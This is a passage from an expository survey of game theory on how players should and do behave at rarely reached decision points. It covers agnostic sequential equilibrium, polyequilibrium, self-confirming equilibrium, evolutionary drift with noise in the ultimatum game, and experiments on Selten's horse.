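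He gives several reasons for doubting that player 2 will take the dollar:

- Player 2 may make a mistake.
- Player 2 may not think the game worth analysing carefully.
- The model may leave out something about player 2's situation.
- Player 2 may have a different idea of what is rational.

In longer games these doubts can compound. Rosenthal describes one in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and assumes that players are more likely to make the better choice when more is at stake. At the last move, player 2 gains 1 by stopping and does so with probability 0.9. Player 1, moving just before, gets 8 from stopping and expects 7.3 from continuing. The difference is only 0.7, so player 1 stops with probability 0.78. Continuing is steadily more likely at earlier moves and certain at the earliest ones, although player 1 stops immediately in every Nash equilibrium.

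Rosenthal had no general method for finding the probabilities. He suggested that players ask themselves which lottery with known odds they would consider as good as relying on the other player, and admitted that this left his approach incomplete. In another of his examples, player 2 moves only if player 1 has departed from every Nash equilibrium. Rosenthal thought it hopeless to say anything sensible about player 2's decision there without information from outside the model, so he agrees with Miller about player 2. But player 1 only needs to judge how likely each reply is, not to resolve player 2's difficulty.

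### Requiring a reply to suit every belief

Milchtaich objects to specifying an unreached reply for a different reason. In a sequential equilibrium, a reply may be optimal only under one particular belief. If we regard an equilibrium as a convention that players have reason to follow, that belief is not part of the convention, because play never reaches the point where it matters. Specifying one reply also excludes others that would be better under equally reasonable beliefs.

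Agnostic sequential equilibrium therefore requires every choice to be optimal under all consistent beliefs, not just one. Milchtaich calls a set of deviations minimally sufficient if it can bring play to an information set but no smaller part of it can. Each such set produces one belief, and all consistent beliefs are averages of these. A choice that is optimal under several beliefs is also optimal under any average of them, so we need only check the beliefs that minimally sufficient sets produce.

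In the three-option game, either B or C alone brings play to player 2, so the beliefs to check are certainty of B and certainty of C. Only x = 1 is optimal if player 2 is certain of C, and only x = 0 is optimal if player 2 is certain of B, so no x is optimal under both beliefs. Every agnostic sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and player 1 picks A in every Nash equilibrium. The game therefore has no agnostic sequential equilibrium, and Miller was right by this definition.

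The outside-option game does have an equilibrium of this kind in which player 1 stays out. Suppose player 1 plans Out, and R after In, while player 2 plans r. If player 1 enters instead, that move alone is enough to bring play to player 2, so the simplest explanation is that player 1 changed only that move and will still pick R. Player 2's best reply is then r, so agnosticism allows Out, which forward induction removes. In the three-option game, forward induction supports A but agnosticism does not.

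Milchtaich considers the preference for simple explanations crude and suggests also looking at what the players stood to gain. One reasonable rule is to set aside an explanation that involves a strictly dominated strategy if another explanation does not. In the three-option game, this rule removes certainty of B and leaves only certainty of C, and A with x = 1 becomes an agnostic sequential equilibrium. In the outside-option game, it removes Out, because entering and picking R is strictly dominated.

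Discarding beliefs can therefore create agnostic sequential equilibria, whereas it can only remove ordinary ones. Milchtaich illustrates this with Beer and Quiche, restricted to pure strategies. Neither of the game's equilibria is agnostic at first. Once we discard the beliefs that the intuitive criterion rules out, the equilibrium in which both types order beer becomes agnostic.

A player who doesn't want to pick a belief could also prepare for the worst. Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Extensive Games*, argues that an irrational move leaves the other player with no basis for assigning probabilities to what comes next. He applies equilibrium reasoning on the path and worst-case reasoning off it. In his example, a player passes up a sure payoff of 4 although continuing can yield at most 3. The opponent then chooses between a safe move, with a payoff of 0, and a risky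 one, with a payoff of 1 if the first player now acts rationally and −99 otherwise. Rothe recommends the safe move, although the risky one is the best response to a rational player.

With the same caution in the three-option game, player 2 would choose x to maximise the smaller of 2(1 − x), the payoff after B, and x, the payoff after C. This gives x = 2/3. The proper equilibrium has the same value, but only by coincidence, because here it comes from player 2's payoffs. If Y after B gave player 2 a payoff of 0.5 instead of 2, caution would give x = 1/3, and player 1's average payoff from C would be 4. Picking C would then be rational, so player 2 would no longer have reason to treat player 1 as irrational.

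### Leaving the reply open

When no reply suits every belief, we can leave several in the solution. Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* defines a solution as a set of allowed strategies for each player. Only the exclusions need to be justified. For each excluded strategy, the player must have an allowed one that does at least as well against every combination of strategies the other players' sets allow. A polyequilibrium predicts only what all the allowed combinations have in common.

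In the three-option game, the set that pairs A with every x from 1/2 to 1 meets this definition. For player 1, A does at least as well as any excluded strategy against each of those replies. For player 2, every reply, allowed or excluded, earns 0 against A. The set predicts that player 1 picks A without committing player 2 to one value of x. But the set's only justification for excluding values of x below 1/2 is that player 2 loses nothing by avoiding them when player 1 picks A, and the Nash equilibria rely on the same weak reason.

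Agnostic sequential polyequilibrium is stricter. The allowed strategy must also do at least as well at each information set, under all the beliefs that the simplest explanations produce. Suppose we want to exclude one value of x and use another in its place:

- If player 1 picked C, the replacement must give X at least as much probability.
- If player 1 picked B, the replacement must give X no more probability.

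Only the original value satisfies both conditions, so player 2's set has to include every x from 0 to 1. That set includes playing Y with certainty, against which C yields 6 and A yields 3. We can then no longer exclude C, so A alone is not a solution even if we leave player 2's reply completely unspecified.

We can't exclude A either. If players use only pure strategies, C would have to do at least as well as A against every allowed reply, so we would also have to exclude X. We can't do that, because X is player 2's best reply to C. We can still exclude B, because A always pays more. The smallest solution therefore excludes only B, leaving player 1 free to pick A or C and player 2 free to reply in any way. The same holds with mixtures, where player 1 may use any mixture of A and C. If we set aside the belief that player 1 picked the dominated option B, the solution can shrink to A with X.

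Leaving the reply completely open works better when player 1's choice doesn't depend on it. In one of Milchtaich's games, Out is player 1's strictly dominant strategy, while player 2's best reply depends on which other move player 1 made. The game has no agnostic sequential equilibrium, but Out with all of player 2's replies is an agnostic sequential polyequilibrium that fully determines the outcome. In the three-option game, A with every x would work the same way if player 1 got at most 3 from C.

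A partly open reply can also give a sharper prediction than a fully specified one. Milchtaich considers a dollar equally likely to be in a blue or a yellow box. Player 1 knows which box holds it and offers to sell this information. Player 2 can buy the information and open the correct box, or refuse and guess. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 can earn anything from 0 to 1/2. For example, player 1 may charge 0.20 because player 2 would refuse any other price and open the blue box, believing that an unexpected price means the dollar is there.

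But if player 1 asked 0.30, the dollar could just as well be in the yellow box. Player 2 would then get 0.70 by buying and nothing by opening the blue box, so we can't exclude buying, and player 1 might gain by raising the price. Above 1/2, refusing and tossing a coin to choose a box is better for player 2 than buying under either belief, so we can exclude buying without deciding which box player 2 would open. An agnostic sequential polyequilibrium predicts only a payoff of 1/2 for player 1.

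One objection to polyequilibrium is that the set of all strategies always qualifies, so a solution always exists but may predict nothing. Milchtaich accepts this and regards the freedom to leave choices open as an advantage. A polyequilibrium also need not contain a Nash equilibrium. In a three-by-three game with only pure strategies, one polyequilibrium guarantees both players at least 2, although the only Nash equilibrium pays each of them 1.

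The agnostic version has a further problem when players can choose from a continuum. In an example by Myerson and Reny, player 1 either lets chance draw a number between 0 and 1 or chooses one. Player 2 sees only the number, and both players want player 2 to match player 1's decision. Chance draws any particular number with probability zero, so the simplest explanation is that player 1 chose it. Player 2 must therefore believe this even if player 1 always leaves the number to chance and nobody has deviated. Milchtaich suggests that the problem may lie in the model, because nobody can transmit or read an arbitrary real number exactly. If chance draws from a finite list, every number on it can have positive probability, and player 2 then has no reason to suspect a deviation.

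## What people and learning processes do at rarely reached nodes

Game theorists often justify Nash equilibrium as the result of learning. People play a game many times against changing opponents, adjust to what they see, and stop when they can't do better. According to Battigalli's *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria* (2026), this process leads to Nash equilibrium only if players observe enough. In the three-option game, a player 1 who always picks A never sees how player 2 would reply, and player 2 never finds out what X and Y would earn, so neither gets any evidence about x, however often they play.

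### Beliefs that experience never corrects

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a weaker kind of equilibrium for such cases. Each player's strategy must be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct along the equilibrium path. Beliefs about unreached information sets may be wrong, because nobody observes anything that contradicts them.

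For example, A and Y are not a Nash equilibrium, but they are self-confirming if player 1 expects X with probability 0.7. Player 1 could keep getting 3 forever without learning that C would yield 6.

Player 1 loses three points per game because of the mistake, but a Nash equilibrium can produce the same outcome. If we replace player 2's real plan with the one player 1 expects, we get a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 still picks A. The same replacement works in any two-player game in which each player has a single belief about the other.

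With three players it can fail, because two of them may be wrong about the third in different ways. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss an example by Fudenberg and Kreps whose tree resembles Selten's horse. The payoffs used here are invented to keep the calculation simple. Player 1 goes across or down, and if player 1 goes across, player 2 also chooses between across and down. If both go across, the game ends and each gets 1. If either goes down, player 3 picks L or R without knowing who went down. L gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, and R does the reverse.

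Let ℓ be the probability that player 3 picks L. Player 1 goes across if 3ℓ ≤ 1, so ℓ must be at most 1/3. Player 2 goes across if 3(1 − ℓ) ≤ 1, so ℓ must be at least 2/3. No ℓ satisfies both conditions, so no Nash equilibrium has both players going across. But if player 1 is sure that player 3 would pick R, and player 2 is sure that player 3 would pick L, each expects a payoff of 0 from going down. Both then go across every time, and because player 3 never moves, neither discovers that they disagree.

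Knowing player 3's payoffs sometimes resolves the disagreement between players 1 and 2. Dekel and colleagues define a stricter concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, in which players also expect others to reply optimally at any information set that those others' own strategies do not rule out. If player 3 prefers L whoever went down, players 1 and 2 must both expect L, and player 1 goes down. If player 3 prefers L after one player's deviation and R after the other's, the disagreement can survive, because players 1 and 2 may disagree about whom player 3 would suspect.

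Player 1 could also go down once to see what happens. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, note that very patient players experiment enough to rule out non-Nash outcomes, but not necessarily enough to justify backward induction. Impatient players have less reason to give up a payoff now for information they can use later.

Play also depends on whether the other players get any practice. In Fudenberg and Kamada's opening example, player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 0 or bet on player 2 in a game of matching pennies against player 3. The bet pays 1.1 if player 2 wins and −0.9 if player 2 loses. If players 2 and 3 play only when player 1 bets, they may never have learned to play well, and player 1 may stay out for fear that player 2 would lose. If they play every time but player 1 doesn't see the results, player 1 can still work out that player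 2 wins half the time. The bet is then worth 0.1 on average, so player 1 should take it.

Levine and Fudenberg's general definition also lets different people in the same role hold different beliefs, which can produce new outcomes even with two players. Suppose a large population plays the outside-option game. Half of the player 1s enter and pick L, player 2s reply l, and these player 1s get a payoff of 3. The other half expect r, so they stay out and get 2. If they see only their own games, they never learn that entering would give them more. A Nash equilibrium would require all player 1s to expect the same reply, which rules out this mixture of Out and entry.

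### Drift

If all player 1s pick A, the share of player 2s who would pick X may also change, because their plans don't affect their payoffs. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, study such changes with differential equations for learning. The stationary states of these equations, at which learning stops, often form connected components whose members differ only in off-path behaviour. Small disturbances can push play along a component, so its stability can depend on what those disturbances are.

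In the entry game, firms stay out if at least two thirds of incumbents would fight. Suppose that share drifts from 80 per cent to 60. A firm that enters now expects 2 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2, which is more than it gets by staying out, so firms start to enter. Incumbents then face real entrants and learn that accommodating them pays more than fighting. The share who would fight falls further, and the outcome in which firms stay out breaks down.

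Drift out of the supporting range does less damage in the three-option game than in the entry game, because learning can restore the deterrent instead of destroying it. If fewer than half of player 2s would pick X, some player 1s switch to C. As long as B remains rare, player 2s learn from these games that X is the better reply, so the share who would pick X rises until A is again player 1's best choice.

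Even inside the range, if a few firms enter by mistake, incumbents who fight them do slightly worse than those who accommodate. This leads some incumbents to stop fighting, so the deterrent lasts only if something replaces them.

### Noise in the ultimatum game

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, examined this possibility in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Subgame perfection requires the responder to accept any positive offer, so the proposer offers as little as possible. In experiments, proposers usually offer much more.

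In the model, the sum is 40 units, proposers offer a whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. There are 40 pure Nash equilibria, one for each amount that proposers might offer and responders might demand. Only the one with an offer of 1 is subgame perfect.

The shares of proposers and responders using each strategy change over time according to replicator dynamics. A strategy spreads if it earns more than its population's average, and the further above average it is, the faster it spreads. Some people also mistake the game for another one and adopt a strategy that suits that game. If s is the share of proposers making a particular offer, it changes at the rate

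(1 − δ)s(π − π̄) + δ(θ − s),

where π is the offer's expected payoff, π̄ is the average payoff of all proposers, δ is the share of proposers who make this mistake, and θ is the share of mistaken proposers who choose this offer. A similar equation applies to responders. In the main calculations, all strategies start out equally common, and mistaken players are equally likely to choose any of them.

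The commonest offer in the long run depends on how noisy the two populations are:

| | Responders' noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposers' noise 0.1** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.01** | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **0.001** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| **0.0001** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Responders get 9 out of 40 if they are noisier than proposers, but the outcome is the subgame-perfect offer of 1 if proposers are at least a hundred times noisier than responders. Reducing all the noise in the same proportion changes almost nothing.

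A smaller version of the game shows why the ratio matters. The proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get nothing. Let y be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. Proposers do best with high offers if 3y ≤ 2, so the supporting range is y ≤ 2/3.

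Suppose almost all proposers make high offers. Let δ₁ be the noise among proposers and δ₂ the noise among responders, both small, and let z be the small share of low offers. Mistakes add low offers at a rate of about δ₁/2, and learning removes them at a rate of z(2 − 3y), because they pay less. These balance at

z = δ₁/(2(2 − 3y)).

Each low offer teaches responders to accept, which raises y at a rate of zy(1 − y). Mistaken responders are equally likely to accept or refuse, which pulls y towards 1/2 at a rate of δ₂(y − 1/2). Setting these rates equal and substituting for z gives

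δ₂/δ₁ = y(1 − y)/((2 − 3y)(2y − 1)).

Between y = 1/2 and y = 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the two forces can't balance. The share who would accept a low offer keeps rising until low offers earn more than high ones, and the population moves to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. If responders are ten times as noisy, y can settle at about 0.53. A low offer then has an expected payoff of 1.59, so proposers keep making high offers. Even then, a population that starts close enough to the subgame-perfect equilibrium stays there.

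Gale and colleagues argue that responders probably are noisier, because they have less at stake. When almost nobody makes a low offer, it hardly matters whether a responder would accept one. In a second set of calculations, players make fewer mistakes when the payoff gap between their best and worst strategies is larger. When all strategies started out equally common, the long-run offer was 9 for all 16 reported combinations of parameters. The assumption that players make more mistakes when less is at stake also produced the fair coin toss in the version of quantal response that weights payoffs by the chance of being reached.

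These results depend on where the noise pushes the responders. In the small game, random mistakes pull y towards 1/2, which is inside the range that supports high offers. If a successful low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, that range would be y ≤ 2/5, and the same mistakes would pull y out of it. High offers would then disappear however noisy the responders were, unless mistaken responders mostly refused. The offer of 9 also changes with the kind of noise, and Gale and colleagues ask readers not to remember their work for that number.

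The width of the range may also explain why Prasnikar and Roth's experiments found play close to subgame perfection in the Best Shot game but not in the ultimatum game. In the Best Shot game, two players contribute to something that benefits both, and only the larger contribution counts. In Gale and colleagues' simplified version, player 1 gets 0.4 from contributing a lot. Contributing little gets player 1 3.7 if player 2 makes up for it and nothing otherwise. Player 1 therefore contributes a lot only if player 2 would make up for a small contribution with probability at most 0.4/3.7, or about 0.11. Random mistakes pull this probability towards 1/2, far outside the range, so the model leads to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

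Gale and colleagues compare their account with the view that responders refuse low offers because they find them unfair. If responders prefer nothing to an unfair share, refusing is optimal for them, and it can be subgame perfect once the payoffs include that preference. If an experiment records only money and choices, researchers can't tell whether responders have this preference or a habit of refusing that survives because it costs little. Gale and colleagues concede that neither theory is easy to refute.

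Experimenters can, however, compare the refusal rate that would justify offering half with the rate proposers actually face. Suppose responders always accept half the sum. A proposer who offers a fifth instead keeps four fifths if the responder accepts, so a refusal rate above 3/8 makes the lower offer a mistake. For smaller offers, the required rate rises towards 1/2. In a 1982 experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, half was the most common offer, and one lower offer had roughly an even chance of refusal. A refusal rate that high makes the lower offer worse than half, so the proposers who offered half may have been maximising their own earnings.

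Refusals of this kind don't show that players have reached one of the model's long-run equilibria, in which almost nobody makes an offer that responders would refuse. Gale and colleagues think laboratory sessions usually end too early for that. In their calculations, play moves quickly to offers of around a fifth, even in some cases where it later moves to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also suggest that people start with habits from everyday bargaining, where a refusal can protect a reputation or leave time to find a better deal.

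### Selten's horse in the laboratory

Neugebauer and colleagues tested Selten's horse in sessions held between 2010 and 2021. In the game's "imperfect" equilibria, player 1 picks L and player 3 picks R, and player 2, who is never reached, must plan to pick R with probability at least 1/3. In its perfect equilibria, players 1 and 2 both pick R, and player 3, who is never reached, must plan to pick R with probability at most 1/4.

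To observe mixtures as well as single moves, the experimenters had a computer play the game 100 times in each period. Each subject chose how many times to play R, and the computer put that subject's moves in random order. Afterwards, subjects saw how often each of the five endings had occurred. They earned either the average payoff from all 100 plays or the payoff from one play chosen at random. The payment method did not significantly affect the distribution of outcomes.

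In the short sessions, 162 subjects played 50 periods, with a new random match each time. The long sessions lasted two hours, enough for 111 to 230 periods. In these sessions, 162 subjects played with changing strangers and 54 played with the same two partners throughout.

| Frequency | Strangers, short | Strangers, long | Partners, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect equilibrium outcome | 0.368 | 0.409 | 0.734 |
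| Perfect equilibrium outcome | 0.169 | 0.156 | 0.099 |
| Player 2 never picks R | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.461 |
| Player 2 picks R less than a third of the time | 0.624 | 0.574 | 0.615 |
| Player 3 picks R at most a quarter of the time | 0.149 | 0.160 | 0.094 |

Among partners, the imperfect equilibrium's outcome occurred in 73 per cent of plays, but the choices of all three players formed such an equilibrium in only about 16 per cent of cases, so the outcomes alone would overstate its success. Player 2's most common choice was a zero probability of R, which is outside both families of equilibria. Player 2's choices fell within the range that supports the imperfect equilibrium only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about two thirds if subjects had chosen a number at random.

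In about a quarter of cases, players 1 and 3 followed the imperfect equilibrium exactly while player 2 planned L for certain. Player 1 would have earned 4 instead of 3 by switching to R, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. It is a self-confirming equilibrium if player 1 believes that player 2 would pick R at least a third of the time. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that players 1 and 3 can't see player 2's departure from equilibrium, so they don't respond to it promptly.

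The experiment therefore supports one step of the argument against the imperfect equilibrium but not the conclusion. Most player 2s leaned towards L, their better reply when player 3 picks R. But the refinement also assumes that player 1 foresees this, and many player 1s either didn't foresee it or had other reasons for picking L.

Neugebauer and colleagues favour the second explanation for the long sessions with strangers, where player 1 picked R about half the time. If player 2 always picks L and player 3 always picks R, an even split gives the players average payoffs of 3.5, 3 and 1. Player 1 could get 4 by always picking R, but player 3 would then get nothing and have reason to switch to L, which would leave player 1 with nothing. Splitting evenly earns player 1 more than any equilibrium does and gives player 3 no reason to switch.

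The averages also fit a simpler explanation. In these sessions, player 2 chose R roughly 35 per cent of the time and player 3 about 70 per cent. Against those frequencies, player 1 could expect about 2.2 from R and 2.1 from L, and so had little to gain from favouring either. Player 2, by contrast, gave up money by choosing R, which paid only 1, while L had an expected payoff of about 2.8.

The experimenters had expected learning to lead to the perfect equilibrium. Most subjects adjusted their choices towards what would have been best in the previous period, although only a third of the player 3s with fixed partners moved that way more often than the opposite way. In a simulation, each player starts with an even split and moves one percentage point per period towards what would have been best in the previous period. Player 2 first moves towards L and player 3 towards R. This makes R attractive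 to player 1, but once player 1 picks R often enough, player 3 turns back towards L, and player 2 then returns to R. The simulation reaches a perfect equilibrium after 165 periods.

The simulation stayed close to most of the short sessions, which ended long before that point. In the long sessions with strangers, the perfect outcome fell from 19 per cent of plays in the first 50 periods to 15 per cent in the last 50. Quantal response also leads to the perfect equilibrium, but only once the sensitivity parameter λ reaches 18. Estimates of λ for the last ten periods of the long sessions were just above 1.

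Fixed partners moved towards the imperfect outcome instead. Neugebauer and colleagues think that subjects in both kinds of long session were drawn to outcomes where nobody could gain without someone else losing. The perfect equilibrium is not such an outcome, because it pays each player 1 while the imperfect one pays 3, 2 and 2. Partners could also reward and punish each other over many periods, so their sessions tested behaviour in a long repeated game as well as in the horse itself.

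As in the Magdeburg sessions, the three players' choices rarely formed an equilibrium in two related experiments that Neugebauer and colleagues cite. Berninghaus, Güth and Li forced every subject to give each move a minimum probability, much as in Selten's perturbed game. Sadanand and Tsakas changed the payoffs slightly and let subjects choose only a single move. A refinement only selects among equilibria, so these results can't show which refinement is right, but they do show that even a perfect equilibrium can predict people's choices poorly.
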